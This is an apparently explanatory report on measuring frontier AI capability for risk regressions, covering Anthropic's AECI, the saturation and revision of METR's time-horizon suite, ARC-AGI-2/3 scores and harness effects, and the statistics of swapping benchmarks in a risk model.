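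The set of benchmarks behind AECI has also changed. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* quotes Anthropic's statement that it based the reading for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. The values for earlier models all shifted slightly in the new plot, apparently because Anthropic recalculated them on the smaller set. Eleven is the clearest published count of evaluations behind a frontier reading, and some of the 11 may have been near their ceilings.

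AECI and ECI readings aren't interchangeable, even when the numbers look alike. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers a best guess that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, whereas progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) reports that METR's appendix puts an unreleased model, Model 4, at 178.6 on AECI, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 174.5 and Mythos 5.1 at 172.5. To place Model 4 on Epoch AI's scale, an analyst would have to link the two indexes using several models with readings on both.

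The estimated ratio also depends on which models are included in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the ratio was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's recent internal models. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier readings were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier readings were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

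The break may be real but have an ordinary cause. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary ECI, even without including any internal models. OpenAI's models had a similar one-off doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic may have gone through the same change later. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the late-2025 break.

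The index can't distinguish between the two explanations because both predict the same rise in scores, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-off change in training would leave progress on a new but steady trend, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could make the trend steeper still. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

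## METR's time horizon suite, its saturation and its replacement

Unlike an index such as the ECI, whose units come from the models and benchmarks in the fit, METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by timing skilled professionals on it. In principle this makes the scale easy to extend, because a harder task can be added without any anchor models as long as someone knows how long it takes a person. But the suite ran short of long tasks within about a year. METR published its revisions and sensitivity analyses, so this is the best documented case of a capability measure saturating.

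### The fit and the first suite

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time:

log-odds(success) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Ho and colleagues use the same S-curve for benchmarks, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty, except that here each model, rather than each benchmark, has its own slope. METR fits the curve separately for each model and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. It computes confidence intervals by resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time.

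*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extrapolating that trend, Kwa and colleagues expected models to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

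The pseudonymous shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the suite that took people between one and four hours, the range in which frontier models progressed during 2025. By the end of that year, the suite was also running out of longer tasks that models could not complete. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that most of the tasks took contractors eight hours or less, that frontier models could already complete many of them, and that it was building longer ones.

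### Version 1.1

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The extra tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, to about three and a half minutes each, and rose by 55% for GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214.

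METR had also changed the software that runs the agents, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it tested three models in all four combinations of software and task suite. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
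|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference. The intervals are wide (73 to 201 minutes for o3 in the last column), so the table doesn't show precisely how much any single model gained or lost. Still, o3's horizon was ten times GPT-4o's in the first column and 24 times in the last, though neither model had changed.

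### What the revision did to the trend

Estimated time horizons fell for weaker models and rose for stronger ones, so the trend got steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. The second change raises the implied growth from about 10-fold a year to about 17-fold.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the three earliest points on the new trend line are the old estimates. The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval, but METR points out that this interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, and most of the tasks were the same.

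Estimates for seven models have been published on both versions, so the mean/sigma conversion described earlier can link the two. Applied to the base-2 logarithms of the models' horizons, it equates one doubling on the old suite with 1.27 doublings on the new one. In a regression of risk on the logarithm of the horizon, switching to the new suite would spread the same rise in incidents over more doublings, making the slope per doubling about a fifth smaller.

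The stretch comes almost entirely from the two GPT-4 versions. Among the other five models, all released in 2025, the stretch is only 1.06, and horizons rose by about 23% on average. An analyst could therefore correct for the revision with a constant shift if the data begin in 2025, but not if they go back to GPT-4.

METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall and worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

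### The last readings

The problem returned within a few weeks. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon, as corrected in March, was about 12 hours, with an upper bound near 60 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so METR had no tasks in the upper half of that interval. The upper bound was again about five times the estimate, a higher ratio than for Opus 4.5 before the revision.

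On May 8, 2026, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The series stopped after that. On its page, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon, and warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

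The curve for Opus 4.6 shows why readings become so uncertain there. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which puts β at about 0.6. With that slope, predicted success falls only from 56% on an eight-hour task to 37% on a 30-hour task. Finding where the curve crosses 50% therefore requires distinguishing success rates a few percentage points apart with 31 long tasks. If each task is close to all-or-nothing for a given model, the average over 31 tasks has a standard error of about nine points, enough to nearly double or halve the horizon. The shorter tasks help estimate the curve, but only if its assumed shape is right.

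### Why estimates at the edge depend on the analyst

In March 2026 METR refitted the data under a range of assumptions, focusing on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the edge of the suite. One change corrected a mistake in the original fit, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had inflated recent horizons, and removing it lowered them by up to 20%. The penalty had also lowered the horizons of weak models, slightly exaggerating the growth between weak and strong models.

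Other choices were judgment calls on which reasonable analysts could disagree. The table shows how some of them affect the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis of the same results | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
| Other reasonable curve shapes | down to about 8 h |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
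| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The curve shape matters because strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person one minute, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower and move its 50% point, the estimated horizon, to longer tasks. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with a perfect record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This is a problem for any risk regression that uses the horizon as its capability covariate, because the horizon can fall when a model improves, especially at the top of the range.

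METR tried alternatives including curves with a built-in failure rate of 0.5% on trivial tasks and curves with no fixed shape. A simpler option, which gave all models the same slope, best predicted results for task families left out of the fit. METR took this as a sign that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

About 15% of the suite is public, and models might have seen those tasks in training. Removing them changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also seems to be particularly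 good at optimisation problems, so METR regards the scores as legitimate. If anything, this makes the result more worrying for the scale, because a handful of legitimate successes added nearly five hours to the horizon.

The third source of disagreement is error in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks are listed among the longest because their times came out too high, so a model that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved a 12-hour one. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

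METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates within its confidence intervals. This is true, but mainly because the intervals are wide. The top and bottom rows of the table are still 1.2 doublings apart. With a risk slope of 0.5 per doubling, choosing one over the other changes the estimated odds of harm by a factor of 1.8.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

All of this assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a regular way with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. METR (2026) had suggested a curve of this general kind in a January note on the measure's limitations, but had kept the simpler one, partly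 so that people could easily understand it.

Task difficulty for AI rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

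This may also explain why the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions changed so much in version 1.1. Those horizons, between 3.5 and 8.5 minutes, are in the flat stretch, where a small change in success rates moves the 50% point a long way.

The new fits predicted held-out results better than METR's on every measure Nguyen and Fithian tried, but most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new fits are nearly the same, so the flat stretch doesn't explain the disagreements about Opus 4.6.

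Nguyen and Fithian's second finding is more useful for a risk regression. Their IRT fit gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The published horizons are therefore a good capability covariate even where they are doubtful as measures of time. The corrected horizons would be a worse covariate, because they jump across the flat stretch while ability rises only a little.

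Their data also support the earlier point that repeated runs of the same task add little. If attempts at the same task were independent, a fit like METR's would predict all successes or all failures for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%, so more runs could not have fixed the suite's saturation.

In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human task times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. The reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts and for the people who failed. Confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. This adjustment goes in the opposite direction to METR's noise correction, so the corrected value for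 a model such as Opus 4.6 may not be as low as the table suggests.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That kind of error is fairly harmless in a risk regression, because multiplying every horizon by the same number adds a constant to the logarithm, which the intercept absorbs without changing the slope or the forecasts. The intercept would not fully absorb an error that depends on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals took on the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short and the strongest models' horizons are too low.

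The 80% horizons are less reliable. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too high because METR's fit ignores how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's alternative curves instead raised the 80% horizons of recent models, by as much as 100%. Moss expects the error to change forecasts of when AI will reach a given level by no more than about a year, since it shifts the horizons of all models alike. But an analyst who needs to know how long a task a model can reliably complete, for instance to judge whether it could finish a particular attack, should not rely on the published 80% horizons.

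### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR released its replacement suite on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days or tenfold growth a year, is close to the original suite's figure since 2024 and longer than version 1.1's. The figures cover different periods, so the difference isn't evidence that progress slowed.

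A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, so at this pace models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2027. The March 2025 forecast was between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The new figure is lower than the last readings on the old suite would suggest. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached a 40-hour working week by late August and about 68 hours by November. The best tested models may have come out some months before November, which would explain part of the gap. The rest may be because 12 hours was too high, as most rows of the Opus 4.6 table imply, or because the new tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. An analyst therefore shouldn't combine readings from the two suites in one regression as if they were on the same scale.

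The human times are again the weak point. Faisal reports that most of those in the new suite are estimates. Human time links the old tasks to the new ones, so any average error in the estimates affects the trend. Suppose the estimates for the new tasks were 1.5 times too long on average. Over a year that spans the change of suite, 3.3 real doublings would look like 3.9, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would appear to be 3.1 months.

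Nguyen and Fithian raise a problem that would remain even with perfect human times. They see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should continue the straight-line relation, and another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes is possible. Horizons would then jump across it with little gain in capability, which would look like an acceleration. A standard fit can't reveal this because it assumes the straight line. Checking for a flat stretch requires models that attempted both old and new tasks, so that IRT can estimate the difficulty of the long tasks without using their human times. METR's post has appendices on difficulty estimation and time horizon diagnostics, which are a good starting point for an analyst planning to use the joined series.

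METR also added tasks that call for judgement and have no automatic check. In one of them, models had to design an AI evaluation for METR's own research. Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough to use, though METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. These ratings can't be derived from a curve of success against human time, and there are few such tasks, so these results have no scale yet.

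The choice of covariate depends on how far the two kinds of work differ. Faisal describes a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At 80% success, Naam put the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Given the problems with the 80% horizons, the exact ratios are not very reliable. A risk regression would absorb a constant gap in its intercept. But if the gap is growing, a regression on METR's horizons will overstate how quickly risk rises for harms that depend on messy, unsupervised work, and a risk analyst should prefer a covariate closer to that work.

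### Entering "at least 16 hours" in a risk regression

Claude Mythos Preview's reading is a censored observation, so it should enter a regression as a bound. METR's notice implies that any other reading above 16 hours on the same suite should be treated the same way, even if the fit gave a specific number such as 40 hours.

An invented example shows the size of the mistake. The capability covariate, x, is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours, so one unit is one doubling. Four models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. A fifth has a true horizon of 32 hours, but its result on the suite is "at least 16 hours". The log-odds of an incident are −7 + 0.5x, and the analyst knows them exactly for every model. The last column gives the forecast for a future model with a horizon of 64 hours, measured on a better suite.

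| How the fifth model enters | Fitted slope per doubling | Predicted risk at 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As exactly 16 hours | 0.60 | 2.9% |
| As 21 hours | 0.56 | 2.4% |
| As 28 hours | 0.52 | 2.0% |
| Left out | 0.50 | 1.8% |
| True horizon, 32 hours | 0.50 | 1.8% |

Entering 16 hours for the fifth model makes the slope 20% too steep and the forecast about 60% too high. It also makes that model look riskier than its capability warrants, since its odds of an incident are about 65% higher than those of a true 16-hour model.

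Leaving the model out works here because the other four points have no noise. With real data, leaving it out discards the most capable model and has the drawbacks described earlier.

The values 21 and 28 come from the release trend. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 and Mythos Preview 140 days later. Version 1.1 puts Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, so at that suite's doubling time of 89 days, the expected horizon for Mythos Preview is almost exactly 16 hours. Suppose models are normally distributed around the trend. Mythos Preview is above the trend, and models above it are on average 0.8 standard deviations above it. This gives 28 hours if the standard deviation is one doubling and 21 hours if it is half a doubling.

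A single filled-in value is enough for a first look, but a full analysis uses the likelihood set out earlier, with the same bell curve as the distribution of horizons above 16 hours (x = 4). An analyst should report the result for several doubling times and curve widths.

The bound is also less certain than it looks, because "at least 16 hours" comes from a fit and, unlike a perfect benchmark score, could change with the choices in METR's March note. If the strictest row of the Opus 4.6 table applied equally to Mythos Preview, the bound would fall from 16 hours to about 7. The analyst can allow for this by replacing the sharp cut-off at x = 4 with a curve that gives the probability of METR reporting "at least 16 hours" for each true horizon. The probability would be low at 4 hours, about 0.5 at 16 and close to 1 at 60.

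Readings just below the limit need similar care. Opus 4.6's 12 hours is formally a measurement, but its upper bound is near 60 hours, so it is little more informative than a bound. It should enter the regression as a distribution over x with a longer tail towards higher horizons.

Models with no time horizon measurement should not get a lower bound. METR left out Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, possibly more because of limited staff time than because of their capability, so no measurement supports coding them as "at least 16 hours". The likelihood should treat their horizons as ordinary missing values, informed only by the models' release dates and other known characteristics.

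## Changing the benchmark in a risk model and reporting the result

When METR replaced its task suite, anyone using its time horizons in a risk regression had to change the capability covariate. Any regression that stays in use after its benchmark is replaced needs the same change. If the analyst handles it badly, predicted risk jumps on the day of the switch even though no AI model has changed.

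For a clean swap in the running example, suppose the replacement is the flatter of the two harder benchmarks described earlier, and its scale converts by the rule from the linking example, old = 0.5 × new + 1.5. A model of capability 4 is then at 5 on the new scale, and the strongest model, of capability 8, is at 13.

### The steps of a swap

1. Run both benchmarks on the same models under the same conditions, following the overlap plan given earlier.
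2. Convert the old readings to the new scale. Models at the old ceiling use their direct readings on the new benchmark. Older models that never took it keep a converted reading, with a larger standard error.
3. Refit the regression on the new scale. If only the units have changed, the new slope is A times the old one and the new intercept is the old intercept plus B times the old slope. In the example, −9 + 0.5 × old becomes −8.25 + 0.25 × new.
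4. Compare the predicted risk of each overlapping model before and after the swap. The differences should be small next to the standard errors of the predictions, and they shouldn't grow steadily from weak models to strong ones.
5. Convert every capability threshold that anyone uses with the old scale.
6. Record exactly which version of the benchmark produced the readings.

An analyst who enters the new readings in the old equation without converting them estimates a 7.6% risk for the strongest model, whose true risk is 0.67%. For the model of capability 2, which has a reading of 1 on the new scale, the estimate is 0.020% instead of 0.034%.

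Step 4 can also reveal differences that correct errors in the old regression. If the old regression included models at the ceiling, its slope was too steep, and the new fit should differ from it. It helps to fix the old regression before changing the benchmark, for example by dropping the models at the ceiling. The table shows predicted risk at each stage.

| True capability | Old fit with capped readings | Old fit without models at the ceiling | New scale |
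|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034% | 0.034% | 0.034% |
| 3 | 0.068% | 0.055% | 0.055% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 0.091% | 0.091% |
| 8 | 0.29% | only a lower bound | 0.67% |

The ceiling causes the change from the second column to the third. Switching benchmarks causes the change from the third to the fourth, which should be close to zero for the overlapping models. Without the third column, a reader can't tell the two effects apart.

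Thresholds are easy to forget because they are often in a policy document rather than the analyst's code. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model scores 90% on the old benchmark, which corresponds to a capability of 3.6 and a risk of 0.075%. A model of that capability scores only 29% on the replacement. If the developer keeps the 90% threshold, the safeguards start at a capability of 6.7, where the risk is 0.35%, nearly five times as high. A threshold written as a level of predicted risk wouldn't need converting, but it would still depend on the regression being right.

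### Why an indicator variable can't replace overlap

Running older models on a new benchmark, so that some models have scores on both, costs money. A tempting shortcut is to combine older models' scores on the old benchmark and newer models' scores on the new one in a single column, then add an indicator variable that equals 1 for the new benchmark, in the hope that it will absorb the difference between the scales.

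In the running example, suppose the four weaker models have old readings of 1 to 4 and the four stronger ones have new readings of 7, 9, 11 and 13. Least squares with the indicator gives a slope of 0.30 and an indicator coefficient of −0.25. That would mean the newer models have 22% lower odds of an incident than older models of equal capability, which is false. The error arises partly because a unit on the new scale is half as large as one on the old scale, and the indicator can only shift the line up or down, not change its slope.

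Allowing a separate slope for each benchmark makes the fit perfect, but the analyst might then conclude that risk rises half as fast with capability among newer models. The analyst can't tell from the data whether a point on the newer benchmark represents a smaller gain in capability or the relation between capability and risk has weakened.

The problem remains even if the two scales have equal units. Suppose they differ only in their zero, by an unknown shift B, and the newer models also carry a real extra risk g at equal capability, perhaps because training changed. The indicator's coefficient is then 0.5 × B + g, and many combinations of B and g give the same value.

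| Shift between the scales (B) | Real change in the newer models' log-odds (g) | Indicator coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | +1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −1, which cuts the odds by 63% | 1.5 |

The "new benchmark" and "newer generation" columns are both 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so no amount of further incident data can separate their effects. Running some older models on the new benchmark gives the analyst an estimate of B that doesn't depend on incidents.

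The indicator becomes useful after a proper conversion, when its coefficient estimates the real change g plus the risk slope times any error in B. With a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.4 in B shifts the coefficient by 0.2, enough to raise or lower the odds by about a fifth.

There is limited time to create overlap between the old and new benchmarks, because developers retire older models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it scheduled GPT-5.2 Thinking for retirement from ChatGPT three months later.

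### From the ceiling of ARC-AGI-2 to the floor of ARC-AGI-3

Sometimes no overlap is possible between the old and new tests, because every model scores near the top of the old one or near the bottom of the new one. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, provided a clear example in 2026.

In ARC-AGI-2, the player has to find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level is the human action count divided by the model's, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a typical person gets 25%. The testers stop a model once it has used five times the human count. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level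 game, right at that limit, would score about 0.27%.

Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out on March 25. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The paper's later table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%.

The same models' scores were well spread out on version 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, lists verified scores of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.8% for Opus 4.6, 58.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2. In March, The Decoder reported 73.3% for GPT-5.4 and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

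By November the situation had reversed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on version 2 and 100% on version 3. The model reached 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. On ARC Prize's standard setup it scored 70.3%, a figure Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The table tracks OpenAI's models through the year.

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
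|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 73.3% | 0.20% | no verified score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% | no verified score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

An analyst who used version 2 as the capability covariate would conclude that most of the year's progress came before July, because the score rose 19 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 and only about three points after that. Any rise in incidents since July would then seem to have occurred at constant capability. On version 3 with the standard setup, the pattern reverses, with a gain of less than eight points by July and more than 60 points afterwards.

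In spring, a regression on version 3 would have been useless. Suppose the log-odds of an incident were −7.0 for GPT-5.4 and −6.9 for Opus 4.6, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fitted slope would be 0.33 per percentage point, and the forecast for a model scoring 70.3% would be practically 100%. If the log-odds for Opus 4.6 were −7.1 instead, the forecast would be practically zero.

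Model rankings also mean little when scores are near the floor. At launch, The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Opus 4.6 third, but the paper's later table has Opus 4.6 first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the newer Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, below its predecessor.

An analyst who had switched versions in March without converting the scale would have seen GPT-5.4's score fall from 73.3% to 0.2%. With a hypothetical risk slope of 0.05 per point, the estimated odds of harm would have dropped by a factor of almost 40.

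Overlap did appear later, but the two versions may be too different to link. ARC Prize's results page covers June to November and gives both scores for 19 models. Only six of them, all released between July and October, score between 5% and 95% on both tests. Across those six, the log-odds of the two scores have a correlation of only about 0.2. GPT-5.6 has the best version 2 score of the six and one of the lowest on version 3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on version 2 and 72.4% on version 3. The correlation is rough because it rests on only six models, the version 3 column mixes test setups, and version 3 scores are squared efficiencies rather than shares of questions answered. Even so, it is far too low to justify using a conversion between the two scores in a risk estimate.

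ARC Prize builds each version from tasks that people find easy and current models can't do, so models score near the floor when a new version is released. That suits a benchmark meant to direct researchers to unsolved problems, but an analyst choosing a successor covariate should prefer a test on which current models already score between about 20% and 60%. The sensible choice in March was to keep version 2, start running version 3 alongside it, and look for a third benchmark of intermediate difficulty.

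### What counts as a new version

A benchmark's name alone doesn't identify how it was scored. ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 in the spring but kept the name. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level moved from the second-best player to the median player, and that the cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%. The net effect was about half a percentage point, which is trivial for a model scoring 60% but as large as the highest frontier score at the time.

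The software around the model matters far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model under two setups. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on reasoning effort, and at least 96.7% with the adapter at every effort setting.

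Comparing scores across setups can therefore exaggerate progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard setup, where the model lost its reasoning after each action, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI answered that with its own settings the model beat Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%. Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% gives a gain of 9.4 log-odds units, while comparing the same two models in the standard setup gives 3.0. If the log-odds of harm rose by 0.3 per unit, the estimated odds of harm would grow 17-fold in the first comparison and 2.5-fold in the second. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same complaint about OpenAI's launch claims.

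The setup can change which model leads. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, but ARC Prize's results page lists Fable at 97.7% and Astra at 100%.

For a risk regression, the better setup is the one closest to the conditions in which incidents occur. If attackers can use a developer's full software, the standard score understates the capability available to them. ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores, so an analyst can choose one and use it consistently.

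Changes in test settings can be harder to notice than a change of benchmark. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer from screenshots, then revised it to 74.0% after introducing a setting that preserves the full image resolution. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, a gain of about ten points over the first figure but only one over the revised figure. OpenAI also notes that its scores on BrowseComp, a web-search test, reflect changes in its search system and in the internet as well as in the models.

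A published table can pair scores from different settings. ARC Prize's results page shows 90.4% and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the first score used maximum reasoning effort and the second used a lower level. At that lower level the model scored 88.3% on version 2, so a link should pair 88.3% with 30.16%.

A version record should include the scoring rule and its date, the question set, the surrounding software, the reasoning effort, the tools, any blocked websites and the date of the run.

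### Freezing the old regression or refitting all history

When a new scale is available, the analyst can either keep the old equation and convert each new score to the old scale, or refit the model on the new scale.

Freezing the equation and its capability scale keeps thresholds stable and lets analysts check forecasts. If an analyst forecast in January that models with a certain score would cause incidents in 0.3% of runs, checking that forecast requires the January equation and scale. Refitting replaces them, so an analyst who refits often may never have to acknowledge a failed forecast.

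Freezing the equation lets conversion errors build up. If each change of benchmark adds an independent 10% error to the size of a unit, the unit is off by about 20% after four changes. For a model five units above the original anchors, that is an error of one unit, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.65 at the running example's slope. A frozen equation also keeps any flaw it had at the start, such as a slope that a ceiling made too steep.

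Refitting uses all the data and corrects old mistakes, but it changes the estimated risk of models that haven't changed. Some of that change may come from a shift in the index, as when Epoch AI's fit revises the difficulty of a new benchmark, and some from new evidence about risk. A reader who sees only the latest numbers can't tell how much comes from each.

The two approaches work well together. The analyst keeps a dated copy of every published regression, with the readings it used, and scores its forecasts on that copy. The current estimate comes from a refit, and each refit includes a table like the one above that traces the change for a fixed list of models. Changing the scale on a schedule, perhaps once or twice a year, also makes it harder to time the change for a more convenient answer.

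Refitting on a new scale can also hide a gap in the data. If the older models were never tested on the new benchmark, their scores on it are converted from the old one, and a smooth line through both periods looks better supported than it is. Plotting converted and direct scores with different symbols is an easy remedy.

### Reporting beyond the measured range

A risk report should state the highest capability at which the data contain both an exact reading and an incident count. In the running example with the old benchmark, that is capability 4. The incident rates of the four models at the ceiling are still valid, and the report can give them, but it can't place those rates on the capability axis.

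The distance between that point and the forecast is easier to judge in time than in capability units. If models gain one unit per quarter, a forecast for capability 8 extrapolates a year of progress.

For capabilities beyond those measured, reporting a range of risk estimates is more honest than reporting a single one, and readers should see how the estimates depend on the treatment of the ceiling. The table shows this for a model of capability 8, whose true risk is 0.67%. It uses the incident data from the earlier example and leaves out chance variation except where it gives an interval.

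| Treatment of the four models at the ceiling | Predicted risk at capability 8 |
|---|---|
| Enter them as capability 5 | 0.29% |
| Drop them and extend the line | 0.67% (95% interval 0.15% to 2.9%) |
| Assume gains of 0.5 per release above the ceiling | 1.2% |
| Assume gains of 1.5 per release above the ceiling | 0.42% |
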